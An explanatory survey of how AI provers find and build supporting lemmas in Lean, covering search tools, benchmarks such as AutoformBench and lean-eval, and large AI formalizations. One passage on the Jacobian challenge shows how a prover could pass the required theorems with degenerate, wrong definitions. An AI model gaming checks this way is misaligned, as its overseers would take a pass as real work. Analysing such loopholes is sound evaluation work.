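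But the third and fifth results together also prove the theorem, because n divides itself and so gcd(n, n) = n. Recall counts only the premises of the one recorded proof, so a selector that ranked these two results first would have a recall@2 of zero, even though a prover could finish the proof with them.

In *LeanSearch v2*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to account for the different sets of lemmas that can prove the same theorem. They took 69 theorems from recent additions to Mathlib and had experts mark which lemmas were interchangeable. Where possible, the experts also worked out a different proof and listed its key lemmas. The researchers then counted how often a search tool found all the lemmas needed for at least one proof. Counting the alternative proofs raised the success rate of their own tool, LeanSearch v2, from 29.0% to 30.4% in the top ten results, or by one theorem. For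 DIVER, a rival tool, the success rate in the top 50 results rose from 31.9% to 37.7%, or by four theorems.

Alternative proofs may be more common than these small gains suggest, because the experts recorded them for only some of the theorems and nobody can list every proof that would work. A low recall score may therefore understate how useful a selector is.

### One theorem, two libraries

A group is cyclic if a single element generates all of it. One of the first theorems in a group theory course is that every group with a prime number of elements is cyclic. Mathlib already contains it, so the proof is one line:

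```lean
theorem prime_order_cyclic {G : Type*} [Group G] {p : ℕ}
    [Fact p.Prime] (h : Nat.card G = p) : IsCyclic G :=
  isCyclic_of_prime_card h
```

The assumption `h` is that G has p elements. The prover only has to find the name `isCyclic_of_prime_card`.

Now imagine an older version of the library without that theorem. The formal statement is the same, but the prover needs an argument:

1. Since p is at least 2, choose an element g other than the identity.
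2. The powers of g form a subgroup. By Lagrange's theorem, its size divides p.
3. Since p is prime, that size is 1 or p.
4. The subgroup contains both g and the identity, so its size is p and it is the whole group.

Lagrange's theorem is in Mathlib as `Subgroup.card_subgroup_dvd_card`, and the fact that a prime has only two divisors is `Nat.dvd_prime`. The prover has to find both and a few smaller results, and think of looking at the powers of g. If the library lacked Lagrange's theorem too, the prover would have to prove it first, by dividing the group into pieces of equal size.

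The difficulty of proving a theorem therefore depends on the library as well as the theorem. A score on the same list of statements can rise because provers improved or because someone added a useful theorem to Mathlib. In ProofBench, for example, Vals AI checks proofs from Harmonic's prover Aristotle against a newer version of Mathlib than it uses for the other systems, which could give Aristotle theorems that the others lack.

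The library also affects which proof is best. Gao and colleagues give the example of the polynomial (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1), which is irreducible when p is prime, meaning that it can't be factored into smaller polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The textbook proof uses a substitution and a test called Eisenstein's criterion. In Lean it is quicker to cite three lemmas from different parts of Mathlib. The first shows that the fraction equals 1 + x + … + xᵖ⁻¹, the second that this sum is a cyclotomic polynomial, and the third that all cyclotomic polynomials are irreducible. The word "cyclotomic" doesn't appear in the problem, so the prover has to recognise the connection before it can search for lemmas about cyclotomic polynomials.

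Sometimes the library doesn't support the better proof. Gao and colleagues describe a theorem in category theory that has a short conceptual proof using sheaves. The contributor who added the theorem to Mathlib used a more elementary argument because the library didn't have enough sheaf theory.

Finding a lemma is also a different skill from using it. On Pham and colleagues' classical theorems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B each scored 5.3% when given only the statements. When the supporting results were supplied too, DeepSeek's score rose fivefold, but Goedel's rose only to 12.3% and Kimina's to 7.0%. The sample was small, though. The percentages fit a set of 57 theorems, in which case Kimina proved only one more.

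### How little contest proofs cite

*Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares contest proofs with proofs from four larger Lean projects. It defines a dependency as a statement that a proof uses from an outside library, such as Mathlib, or from another module of the same project.

| Source of the proofs | Average dependencies per proof |
|---|---|
| miniF2F | 2.66 |
| PutnamBench | 10.74 |
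| Analysis | 35.38 |
| PhysLean, a physics library | 38.53 |
| A community project on Fermat's Last Theorem | 39.07 |
| PFR, a project on a conjecture about sums of sets | 40.64 |

The gap is large, but the two groups of proofs are not directly comparable. The averages seem to describe proofs that Lu and colleagues collected for experiments on shortening Lean code. They took 45 theorems from each research project, aiming for 30 with proofs of more than 500 tokens, and longer proofs naturally cite more results. The contest proofs came from an earlier study of proof shortening and covered 194 miniF2F problems but only 75 from PutnamBench, about a ninth of that benchmark.

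The research figures also include lemmas from the projects themselves. A proof in PFR may cite dozens of results written for the project, whereas a Putnam problem has no project lemmas to cite. So the 40.64 dependencies are not all theorems that someone had to find in Mathlib.

Different proofs of the same theorem can also have different dependency counts. When Lu and colleagues had an AI system shorten the proofs, the count fell for 51% of the miniF2F proofs and 64% of the PutnamBench proofs.

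A typical miniF2F proof needs very little from the library. Tactics like `nlinarith` and `ring` carry out much of the proof, and a prover can use them without looking anything up. PutnamBench proofs need more from the library, but the problems come from a contest that students take without books.

The number of lemmas a proof cites is a poor guide to how hard they are to find. The cyclotomic proof needs only three lemmas, but finding them takes more insight than citing forty results from the previous page.

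### Tests where the lemma matters

Yang and colleagues noticed that the usual way of testing provers on Mathlib, which splits its theorems randomly into training and test sets, rewarded memorization too much. Mathlib contributors often write several similar theorems in a row. For example, two neighbouring theorems about quaternions, a four-dimensional number system, have the same one-line proof. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the prover can repeat the proof it has already seen.

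In the harder split, the recorded proof of every test theorem uses at least one premise that no training proof uses. Each split had 2,000 test theorems. The table shows the share that each system proved, with one attempt of up to ten minutes per theorem.

| System | Random split | Split with unseen premises |
|---|---|---|
| `tidy`, a fixed set of heuristics | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% |
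| Yang and colleagues' prover without premise selection | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| The same prover with premise selection (ReProver) | 51.2% | 26.3% |

Memorisation can explain only part of the drop, because `tidy` learned nothing from the training proofs and still lost more than three-quarters of its score. The theorems in the second split must also be harder for other reasons. Premise selection added about three points on both splits, although the selector's recall@10 fell from 38.4% to 27.6% with unseen premises.

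The prover without premise selection still proved 23.2% of the theorems in the harder split, although each theorem's recorded proof uses at least one premise that never appeared in the training proofs. It may have guessed the names of some unfamiliar premises, or found proofs that didn't need them. A test designer can check that a known proof uses an unfamiliar premise, but can't easily rule out other proofs that avoid it.

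*miniCTX* (Hu, Zhu and Welleck, 2024) tests provers on theorems from real projects and gives them the Lean code that comes before each theorem. For instance, a project on the prime number theorem defines rectangles in the complex plane and proves facts about them, then defines squares and uses those facts to prove theorems about squares. If a prover finished training before the project began, these results can't have been in its training data, so it has to get them from the preceding code.

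miniCTX has 762 theorems from six sources, divided equally between validation and test sets. The text that precedes a theorem averages 18,690 tokens, against 153 for miniF2F. Hu and colleagues chose some theorems because they were recent and others because their files depended heavily on earlier results. Models that could read the preceding code did much better than models that saw only the current goal. On miniF2F this advantage hardly showed, because there is so little to read.

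Only part of that advantage comes from lemmas. The preceding code also contains comments, notation and proofs of similar theorems that a model can imitate. These also help people who work on such projects, so the test is realistic, but its score also reflects skills other than finding lemmas.

*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) has 200 problems from graduate courses and qualifying exams. Some of the solutions depend on theorems that had only recently been added to Mathlib. A model could prove such a theorem again, but it would do better to look it up. Models get 40 turns to search Mathlib, run Lean code and submit a proof. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 33.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro was second with 18.5%.

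By October, four systems had solved every problem in ProofBench, Vals AI's current version of the test. Vals AI warns against comparing scores across versions, but such problems are clearly no longer difficult for the strongest models. An overall score also doesn't separate the problems that need a recent theorem from the others, so it doesn't directly measure how well a model looks up theorems.

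Ravi and colleagues and Vals AI both describe models that fail by searching for a lemma that doesn't exist, trying one variation after another. After several empty searches, a prover has to decide whether to keep looking for the lemma under another name or prove the result itself. Ravi and colleagues found a modest tendency for models that ran more Lean code to score higher. Vals AI's later results, which cover many more models, show no such pattern in how models divide their effort between searching and running code. Some of the strongest models make far fewer calls of either kind. They tend to look for a specific lemma, confirm in Lean that it works, and submit.

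### Searching by pattern and by meaning

Both versions of that test use Loogle, a search tool that looks for patterns in formal statements. A query for `IsCyclic, Nat.Prime` lists the theorems that mention both cyclic groups and prime numbers, including the one about groups of prime order. Loogle is precise, but the user has to know the library's names for the concepts.

LeanSearch v2 searches by meaning. To build it, Gao and colleagues had a language model write an English description of every definition and theorem in Mathlib. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool converts a query into a list in the same way and finds the 50 entries with the closest lists. A third model then ranks these entries by comparing each with the query.

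Gao and colleagues tested this on 810 queries, each with one correct result. LeanSearch v2 had the correct result in its top ten for 78.0% of the queries, compared with 69.8% for Lean Finder and 56.9% for LeanExplore, two other tools that search by meaning.

The gap was widest when a query described only a special case. Hall's marriage theorem, for example, gives the exact condition under which you can choose a different element from each set in a collection. Someone who needs it may be thinking of matching n men with n women, but the Lean version doesn't mention men or women. LeanSearch v2 found the right theorem for 18 of the 23 queries of this kind, and Lean Finder found it for 8.

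These queries already describe the theorem the user wants. A prover usually starts with only the statement it has to prove, and the necessary lemmas may not resemble that statement. LeanSearch v2 therefore has a second mode, in which a language model sketches a proof, searches for a result to support each step, and revises the sketch if the library can't support it.

On the 69 recent Mathlib theorems, this mode of LeanSearch v2 found an average of 46.1% of the necessary lemmas in its top ten results, counting interchangeable lemmas as one. The best selector that looked only at the formal goal found 9.3%. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the selectors were designed to find the next step of a proof and searched different lists of premises. Even LeanSearch v2 found everything needed for a complete proof for only 30.4% of the theorems.

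Better search led to more proofs. Gao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight rounds to revise its work on FATE-H, a set of 100 graduate algebra problems. The model solved four without search and 20 with the second mode of LeanSearch v2. On 50 of the recent Mathlib theorems, the number solved rose from two to seven.

### Following the dependencies

*Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adds a graph of how Mathlib's results depend on each other. The graph contains 310,579 definitions and theorems and about 4.5 million links, each from one item to another that it uses. Lean Graph Search first finds 50 results by meaning, as LeanSearch v2 does, and then follows the links to reach results that the first search may have missed.

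It decides which of these matter using a version of PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. An imaginary walker starts at one of the 50 results and repeatedly follows a random arrow. At each step, the walker has a 15% chance of returning to one of those 50 results instead. The more often the walker visits a result, the higher that result scores.

Suppose the first search finds only two theorems, A and B, with equal scores, and both depend only on a lemma C. C has no arrows leading out, so the walker goes from C back to A or B. From A or B, it moves to C with probability 0.85. If c is the share of time it spends at C, then c = 0.85 × (1 − c), which gives c ≈ 46%, while A and B get 27% each. C ranks first even though it may share little wording with the query.

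A widely used result could also score highly this way, so the program lowers the scores of results with many connections and checks the remaining candidates against the original query.

One query described a natural transformation, a standard idea in category theory, without naming it. LeanSearch v2 found `NatTrans.mk`, which builds natural transformations, but its first 100 results did not include the definition itself, `NatTrans`. Lean Graph Search followed the link from `NatTrans.mk` to `NatTrans` and ranked the definition third.

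In Xu and colleagues' tests on the same 810 queries, following dependencies raised recall@100 from 82.7% to 94.7%. Gao and colleagues had reported 85.8% for LeanSearch v2, so the true gain may be closer to nine points than twelve. Lean Graph Search's recall@10 was 79.4%, barely above the 78.0% that Gao and colleagues reported. It therefore helps mainly with longer lists, which a language model can read more easily than a person can.

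Xu and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro try to prove theorems with and without search, allowing up to 32 rounds of revision. The table shows how many theorems the model proved when it searched only after a failed attempt.

| Problems | No search | LeanSearch v2 | Lean Graph Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATE-H, graduate algebra (100) | 47 | 70 | 71 |
| Recent Mathlib theorems (50) | 23 | 39 | 41 |
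| Olympiad problems (60) | 24 | 27 | 31 |
| Total (210) | 94 | 136 | 143 |

Having a search tool mattered much more than which tool it was. LeanSearch v2 added 42 problems to the total, and Lean Graph Search another seven. Which tool did better also depended on the set-up. When the model planned its proof and searched before the first attempt, it solved 143 problems with Lean Graph Search and 145 with LeanSearch v2. When it also kept a record of its failures, it solved 151 with Lean Graph Search and 142 with LeanSearch v2. Differences of a few problems could easily be due to chance.

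The results differ far more between the rows of the table than between its last two columns. LeanSearch v2 raised the success rate by 32 percentage points on the recent Mathlib theorems, but by only five on the olympiad problems. It also cut the cost of the work on the Mathlib theorems by about a fifth, by reducing spending on failed attempts, but raised the cost of the olympiad problems by at least 40%. This fits Requena and colleagues' finding that search tools helped their prover less than Lean's error messages did, since they tested on PutnamBench, which also consists of contest problems. A search tool that looks almost useless on a contest benchmark can therefore be very helpful in other work.

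A strong model can also make up for poor search. Within eight rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 35 of the FATE-H problems with no search tool, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 20 with the best one. Gemini may have remembered the names of the lemmas it needed, or it may have proved them again. Gao and colleagues point out that a capable agent can do without a good search tool by rewording its queries many times or by proving the missing lemmas itself. An accepted proof therefore doesn't show that the prover found the right lemma. To find out, someone would have to check whether the proof cites the library's result or contains a new proof of it.

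All of these searches take place inside a formal library, where every result has a name, explicit assumptions and a checked proof, and concerns objects already defined in Lean. A prover can therefore try a lemma and use Lean to check almost immediately whether it fits. Ravi and colleagues also chose only problems that can be stated and proved with the current Mathlib, so their provers never need a theorem that exists only on paper. A published theorem may use different definitions or leave out a condition that its readers would assume. Even after finding the right paper, a prover would have to translate the theorem into Lean and prove it there before using it.

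## Proving theorems whose supporting theory is missing from the library

A theorem can be easy to state in Lean and still be a long way from anything in Mathlib. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem is a good example. It concerns regions that are closed, bounded and convex, which means they have no dents or holes. If a continuous function sends every point of such a region to a point in the same region, at least one point stays where it is. This version is adapted from lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, the scoreboard of the Lean Eval benchmark:

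```lean
theorem brouwer_fixed_point {d : ℕ}
    {K : Set (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin d))}
    (hK : IsCompact K) (hconv : Convex ℝ K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    (f : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin d) → EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin d))
    (hf : ContinuousOn f K) (hmaps : Set.MapsTo f K K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, f x = x := by
  sorry
```

Every term in this statement is in Mathlib, but the usual proofs rely on ideas that the statement doesn't mention. If Mathlib lacks those ideas, the prover has to supply them.

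### Building a small theory

Suppose the region is a triangle. Each point has three coordinates that measure how close it is to each corner. They are never negative and always add up to 1. If `f` moves a point, at least one of its coordinates must fall, because the total stays the same. Label each point 0, 1 or 2 according to a coordinate that falls.

We then cut the triangle into many small triangles. Sperner's lemma guarantees that one of them has all three labels at its corners. As the cuts get finer, some sequence of these triangles closes in on a single point. Since `f` is continuous, it cannot increase any of that point's coordinates. Their sum is fixed, so none can decrease either, and `f` leaves the point where it is.

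To turn this into Lean, the prover first has to decide how to describe the small triangles. A definition based on the picture would involve a lot of tedious geometry. It is easier to give each corner three whole-number coordinates that add up to n:

```lean
structure GridPoint (n : ℕ) where
  (a b c : ℕ)
  sum_eq : a + b + c = n

def Near {n : ℕ} (p q : GridPoint n) : Prop :=
  p.a ≤ q.a + 1 ∧ q.a ≤ p.a + 1 ∧ p.b ≤ q.b + 1 ∧
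  q.b ≤ p.b + 1 ∧ p.c ≤ q.c + 1 ∧ q.c ≤ p.c + 1

lemma sperner {n : ℕ} (label : GridPoint n → Fin 3)
    (h0 : ∀ p, label p = 0 → p.a ≠ 0)
    (h1 : ∀ p, label p = 1 → p.b ≠ 0)
    (h2 : ∀ p, label p = 2 → p.c ≠ 0) :
    ∃ p q r, Near p q ∧ Near q r ∧ Near p r ∧
      label p = 0 ∧ label q = 1 ∧ label r = 2 := by
  sorry
```

Two points are `Near` each other if no coordinate differs by more than 1, so three different points that are all near each other form a small triangle. The prover has to prove `sperner`, which is now a counting problem. The theorem is about real numbers, so the prover must then divide the grid coordinates by n and use Mathlib's results on compact sets to find the limit point. It must also extend the argument from triangles to other convex regions and to any number of dimensions.

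A poor definition is less dangerous inside a proof than inside a formal statement. If `Near` allowed differences of 2 instead of 1, the points would still converge and the proof would still work. A definition bad enough to break the argument would waste the prover's time, but it would not make the kernel accept a false theorem.

### FATE-X and SorryDB

A benchmark can also supply new definitions but none of the theory about them. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced FATE-X, which has 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. In 38 of them, the Lean file begins by defining concepts that Mathlib lacked, such as Gorenstein rings, with an average of 2.4 new definitions per file. Mathlib has no lemmas about concepts it doesn't define, so the prover has to prove even the basic facts about them.

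None of the eight models that Jiang and colleagues tested in 2025 solved any FATE-X problems in 64 attempts. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in algebra, working on paper with half an hour per problem, solved 21%. In 2026, the agent loop h1 solved 90 of the 100 problems with GPT-5.6 Sol. Models had improved by then, but the earlier ones also wrote whole proofs without any feedback from Lean. Jiang and colleagues had found that the models' informal reasoning was right much more often than their Lean code, so the original 0% partly reflected how badly they wrote Lean.

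Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026), in *SorryDB*, took their tasks from work in progress. SorryDB collects the gaps that people have marked with `sorry` in 78 public Lean projects. Its January 2026 snapshot has 5,663 tasks. The team tested models from late 2025 on 1,000 of the newest:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| A fixed list of tactics | 8.4% |
| Gemini Flash 3, 32 separate attempts | 20.5% |
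| Gemini Flash 3, up to 16 rounds with Lean's errors | 27.9% |
| The same with a library search tool | 30.3% |
| All methods tested, combined | 35.7% |

Current models would probably do better. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the gaps may be in false statements.

One task came from a project on Brownian motion, the mathematics of random movement. The project defines a path as càdlàg if it is continuous from the right and has a limit from the left at every point. The task was to show that if a path is càdlàg, so is the square of its distance from zero. Gemini with the search tool kept looking for a suitable lemma and failed. Without the tool, it used the project's definition and proved both conditions directly in a few lines.

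SorryDB sets proofs in a realistic context but restricts what a prover can add. Letson and colleagues note that their checker rejects solutions that add separate lemmas or import more of the library. A prover could state intermediate claims inside its proof, but it couldn't develop a small theory of grid points outside it. SorryDB therefore mostly tests whether a prover can work with a project's existing theory.

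### AutoformBench

In November 2026, researchers at Meta released *AutoformBench* to test whether provers can build the missing theory themselves. They chose 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, mostly lecture notes from MIT courses. The theorems had to go beyond Mathlib but stay close enough that a prover could plausibly reach them by building on the library.

The prover gets the formal statement, the definitions needed to state it, and the passage from the source with an informal proof. Removing this passage made little difference. The prover can add any number of definitions and lemmas. There is one blank to fill in 230 tasks, and between two and 59 in the other 111. A task counts as solved only if comparator accepts every blank.

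Each model had one run per task, with a $200 budget and no internet access. It could edit files, test Lean snippets, compile its whole submission, and search Mathlib with Loogle. Models often stopped early, so if one stopped before spending 10% of its budget, the researchers normally told it to keep going. The last column of the table shows what the scores would have been without this rule.

| Model | Tasks solved | Share | Solved without being told to continue |
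|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 82.4% | 269 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 61.9% | 211 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 58.9% | 184 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 53.1% | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 52.8% | 141 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 52.5% | 138 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 48.4% | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 44.6% | 146 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 44.0% | 150 |

Mostly the same tasks were hard for each model. All nine models solved the same 129 tasks, and none solved another 59. Astra solved 66 tasks that every other model missed, and the other eight together solved only one that Astra missed.

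Of the 1,369 failed runs, 1,327 ended because the model gave up, and only 42 reached the spending limit. The whole test cost about $125,600, and 62% of that went to failed runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost only about $4,000 to run on all 341 tasks and solved almost as many as Claude Fable 5.

A model with a workable plan can still fail because it stops before finishing the proof. Claude Opus 5 solved 211 tasks in the researchers' own loop and 218 when they ran it again in Claude Code. The 218 included 20 tasks it had missed in the researchers' loop, and in 18 of these it had followed the same mathematical plan both times. One was Bézout's theorem, which counts the points where curves or their higher-dimensional counterparts meet. The model wrote 442 lines in the researchers' loop and stopped with the central part unfinished, but in Claude Code it wrote 1,740 lines and completed the proof. The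 overall difference was small because the model also missed 13 tasks in Claude Code that it had solved in the researchers' loop.

### What Astra had to build

The team took Astra's 281 accepted solutions and traced which parts each final proof depended on, leaving out abandoned attempts. Astra used auxiliary lemmas in 92.9% of the solutions and new definitions in 73.3%. The median solution had 300 lines and 24 supporting items, and the longest had 2,640 lines. Only 6% of the code was in the proofs of the benchmark's theorems, and the rest was supporting material.

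Tasks with a single blank were not much simpler in this respect, since Astra used auxiliary lemmas in 90.4% of those it solved. A file with one theorem and one `sorry` looks like a PutnamBench problem, so a task's format is a poor guide to how much theory it needs.

The number of lemmas isn't a good guide either. Astra's median solution used 20 lemmas, and Aleph's PutnamBench proofs contain about 17 on average. A median and an average aren't directly comparable, but these are close enough to show that a contest proof can have as many lemmas as a piece of new theory. New definitions are better evidence that a prover had to build new theory, although some may just be shorthand.

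The longer Astra's solution to a task was, the fewer models tended to solve that task (correlation −0.84). Results also varied widely by subject. Astra solved all 25 tasks in high-dimensional statistics but only 11 of 27 on elliptic curves. The other models mostly struggled with the same subjects, so the benchmark researchers doubt that any of them specializes in a particular field and think the amount of missing theory matters more.

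### Running Lean matters more than the search tool

The researchers also tested how much the tools contributed. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash one attempt at each of the 230 single-blank tasks, with no tools and no feedback. Sol solved 2.6% and Gemini 1.3%, compared with 70.9% and 64.3% with the full set of tools.

Then they removed tools one at a time on a smaller set of 72 tasks. Each model ran three times with all the tools available and once in each of the other conditions.

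| Tools available | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
| No Loogle | 44 | 35 |
| No way to try out pieces of Lean code | 45 | 36 |
| No command to compile the submission | 39 | 24 |
| No way to run Lean at all | 4 | 1 |
| Files only | 1 | 1 |

A model that can't run Lean can't find its mistakes, and it is bound to make some over hundreds of lines. Removing only one of the two ways to run Lean did much less harm than removing both, because the models could partly replace one with the other.

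Removing Loogle changed almost nothing, although search tools brought large gains on graduate algebra problems. The models in this test could still look through the library's files, and Sol's median number of file reads rose from about 7 to 55 per task without Loogle. The result therefore shows only that a model can replace this particular search tool with another way of searching. The benchmark also avoids theorems that follow quickly from an existing library result, so there is less to find.

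Provers that can run Lean still fail on many problems that need theory missing from the library. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines why this happens in applied mathematics. Its 1,000 theorems come from textbook exercises on subjects such as optimization, and many depend on elementary results that Mathlib doesn't contain in a usable form. Given eight hours for each of 200 exercises, the agent systems M2F and Harmonic's Aristotle solved 143 and 125 respectively.

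The team then sorted the failures by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. They blamed missing or misused library material for 31 of M2F's 57 failures and 38 of Aristotle's 75. Poor planning or losing track of a long proof was more common, with 39 and 52 cases. The first category combines lemmas that don't exist with lemmas the prover misused, so it doesn't show how often missing theory was the obstacle. Even if Mathlib had every missing result, many of these proofs would probably still fail for lack of a workable plan.

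### lean-eval

Lean Eval consists mainly of hard theorems that are already known. The organizers look for problems that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's definitions, plus about a page of extra material, and that preferably have a published proof. They hoped that most of the problems would be out of reach at launch. They usually dropped candidates that Aristotle could solve in a single query, which puts Aristotle at a disadvantage on the scoreboard.

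The statements are often very short compared with their proofs. One is that there are exactly 17 wallpaper groups, the possible symmetry types of a repeating flat pattern. Another is that the Mandelbrot set, a well-known fractal, is connected:

```lean
theorem mandelbrot_connected : IsConnected Mandelbrot := by
  sorry
```

On June 1, 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover led with 45 problems solved, including Brouwer's theorem. By November 23, Axiom Prover was first with 264, according to lean-eval. The organizers keep adding problems, so these counts aren't shares of a fixed set. Participants choose their own methods and budgets, since a solution only has to be correct and pass the checks. A prover could not solve nearly as many as 264 theorems of this kind by looking up library results.

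A solution can also import three outside libraries: Lean Pool, CFSG and Stacks. According to Lean's README, problem statements can't use them, and any other supporting code must be part of the submission. Importing results is closer to how mathematicians work, since they can build on other people's results, but it makes a pass harder to interpret, because a prover that imports the hardest step hasn't shown that it could prove that step. CFSG and Stacks don't currently work with the benchmark, according to the README, because they depend on different versions of Lean or Mathlib.

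Some problems require the prover to supply definitions as well as proofs. In the Jacobian challenge, the prover has to define a curve's genus (a whole number that measures its complexity) and its Jacobian (a related space whose points can be added together). It then has to prove theorems that hold for the correct definitions. One is that suitable maps from the curve to other spaces of this kind factor through the Jacobian in exactly one way. This requirement is meant to prevent a prover from defining every Jacobian as a single point.

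But in the algebraic version of the problem, that theorem applies only to curves that have a point with coordinates in the chosen number system. A prover could define every curve without one to have genus 0 and a single point as its Jacobian, and not violate any of the required theorems. This definition would be wrong for the curve y² = −x⁴ − 1, which has genus 1 but no real points, because the right side is always negative. As with PutnamBench's answer blanks, someone has to read the definitions to know what the prover has done.

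Axiom Prover's list of solved problems includes the Jacobian challenge. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote the challenge. He also leads a community project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which requires Jacobians and much else.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is much larger than any benchmark task. At 13 million lines, it is nearly 5,000 times as long as Astra's longest AutoformBench solution. The run began on August 7, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Claude had the overall argument to work from, because it followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's proof, but it had to build the supporting theory in Lean, including large parts of algebra, geometry and number theory.

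The first attempts failed. The agents lost track of which results depended on which and repeated each other's work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026) from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab members and collaborators developed for large formalization projects, and dozens of Claude agents worked together through it.

Prove2Me keeps a graph of how theorem statements depend on one another. An agent can use the graph to decide what to prove next, even if it remembers nothing of the earlier work. The platform stores statements and proofs in separate files, which makes compilation faster. It also stores a plain-language description of each theorem, so agents can search for a result before proving it again. People and AI agents can work in parallel on the platform's projects, which DAPLab (2026) calls "missions".

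According to Anthropic, Tianyi Peng, the researcher who started the project, occasionally told the agents what to work on, for example by suggesting that Jacobians were a high priority. Choosing what to build first is one of the hardest parts of a project this size, and it isn't clear how well the agents would have done it alone.

The agents used about six billion output tokens, but smaller projects need fewer. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize, in three days, Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

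No current benchmark is a good test of whether a prover can build on its earlier work. In AutoformBench, every task has its own workspace, so a prover that develops theory about elliptic curves for one task can't reuse it in the next. The researchers suggest testing whether agents can notice that several theorems need the same missing theory, build it once and reuse it.

### Quality that a pass does not record

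Reuse also depends on how well the code is written, which these benchmarks don't grade. lean-eval explicitly does not try to measure whether code is readable or reusable. *AutoformBench* warns that an accepted proof may not be general or maintainable enough for a library like Mathlib.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, shows how large the differences can be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it in November 2026, according to the news site Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies the first version, which had 17 million lines of Lean, as correct. A 76,000-line version followed within days, and mathematician Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude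 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it passed his computer checks too. A benchmark would give both versions the same score, but people have a much better chance of reading and maintaining the shorter one.

Lu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually rewards AI provers for correct proofs, even when half the steps are unnecessary, so it does little to encourage short proofs. Their system shortened contest proofs by over 70% on average, and proofs from research projects by over 20%. AI provers wrote the contest proofs, while people wrote most of the code in the research projects, so the gap may partly reflect who wrote them. The research proofs also depend on many more lemmas, which makes them harder to shorten.

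Shorter code isn't always better. A single powerful tactic can replace ten simple steps but take much longer to run, and Lu and colleagues found only a weak relationship between proof length and compile time. A one-line proof may also give a reader no idea why the theorem is true.

Proofs also need maintenance because new versions of Lean and Mathlib, which come out almost every week, often rename lemmas or change how tactics behave. A benchmark avoids this by using one fixed version of the library, but a proof that other people want to use has to keep working. Lu and colleagues found that their shortened miniF2F proofs compiled under more of the later versions than the originals did. The maintainers of a proof with millions of lines have to keep repairing it or leave it tied to an old version of the library.

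The choice of definitions may matter most for reuse. The grid points above are enough to prove Sperner's lemma for a triangle, but anyone who needed the lemma in four dimensions would have to start again. A more general definition would take longer to set up and earn no extra credit on a benchmark, but it could support many other theorems.

The Fermat proof is some evidence that later proofs can rely on AI-written definitions. Buzzard told Anthropic that such code is "now robust enough to be built upon", because the proof has many layers, each relying on the ones below. So far, though, that mostly shows Claude building on its own work within one project. The evidence would be stronger if people or other provers chose to use those definitions for new theorems.

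A benchmark could test this directly by giving a prover two related theorems in turn and measuring how much work the second proof takes with and without the code from the first. If that code contains good definitions and general lemmas, the second proof should take much less work with it. Researchers could also give the code to a different prover to see whether a prover that didn't write it can use it.

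## Using the literature and recognising that an outside result is needed

Mathematicians seldom build a supporting theory from scratch if someone has already published it. They find the result they need, check that it applies, and cite it. An external lemma is a result that a proof needs but that is in neither the task nor the prover's library.

To use an external lemma, you have to notice that your argument is missing a known kind of result, work out what that result would state, find it under whatever name it has in the literature, and check that its assumptions hold. Then you can cite it or, in Lean, prove it.

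### A missing fact about cones

*Complete moduli of cubic threefolds and their intermediate Jacobians* shows how far the necessary result can be from the original problem. A cubic threefold is a three-dimensional shape defined by an equation of degree 3, and its intermediate Jacobian is a second geometric object that encodes much of its structure. The paper studies what happens to the Jacobian as the threefold deforms into a limiting shape. Describing the limits requires enlarging the space of Jacobians. Two standard ways to do this are the second Voronoi and perfect-cone compactifications, each described by a collection of cones.

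At one point the proof depends on which cones the two collections share. This is no longer a question about cubic threefolds, and two other mathematicians, Melo and Viviani, had already shown that the shared cones are exactly those that come from matroids, combinatorial structures that generalize linear independence. The paper cites their result instead of proving it again.

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned this citation into a test in *Re²Math*. They gave seven language models the citing paper's setup, its main theorem and the lines just before the citation. Each model had to find a published result that would justify the next step, and all seven failed.

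None of them described the missing fact correctly. All seven search queries included "monodromy", which is how an object changes when carried around a loop, and most also mentioned cubic threefolds or boundaries. One mentioned Voronoi, but none mentioned matroids. Melo and Viviani's paper was not among the first 20 results for any query. One model, Grok 4, found a true statement about the limits of intermediate Jacobians, but that statement didn't imply the fact about cones.

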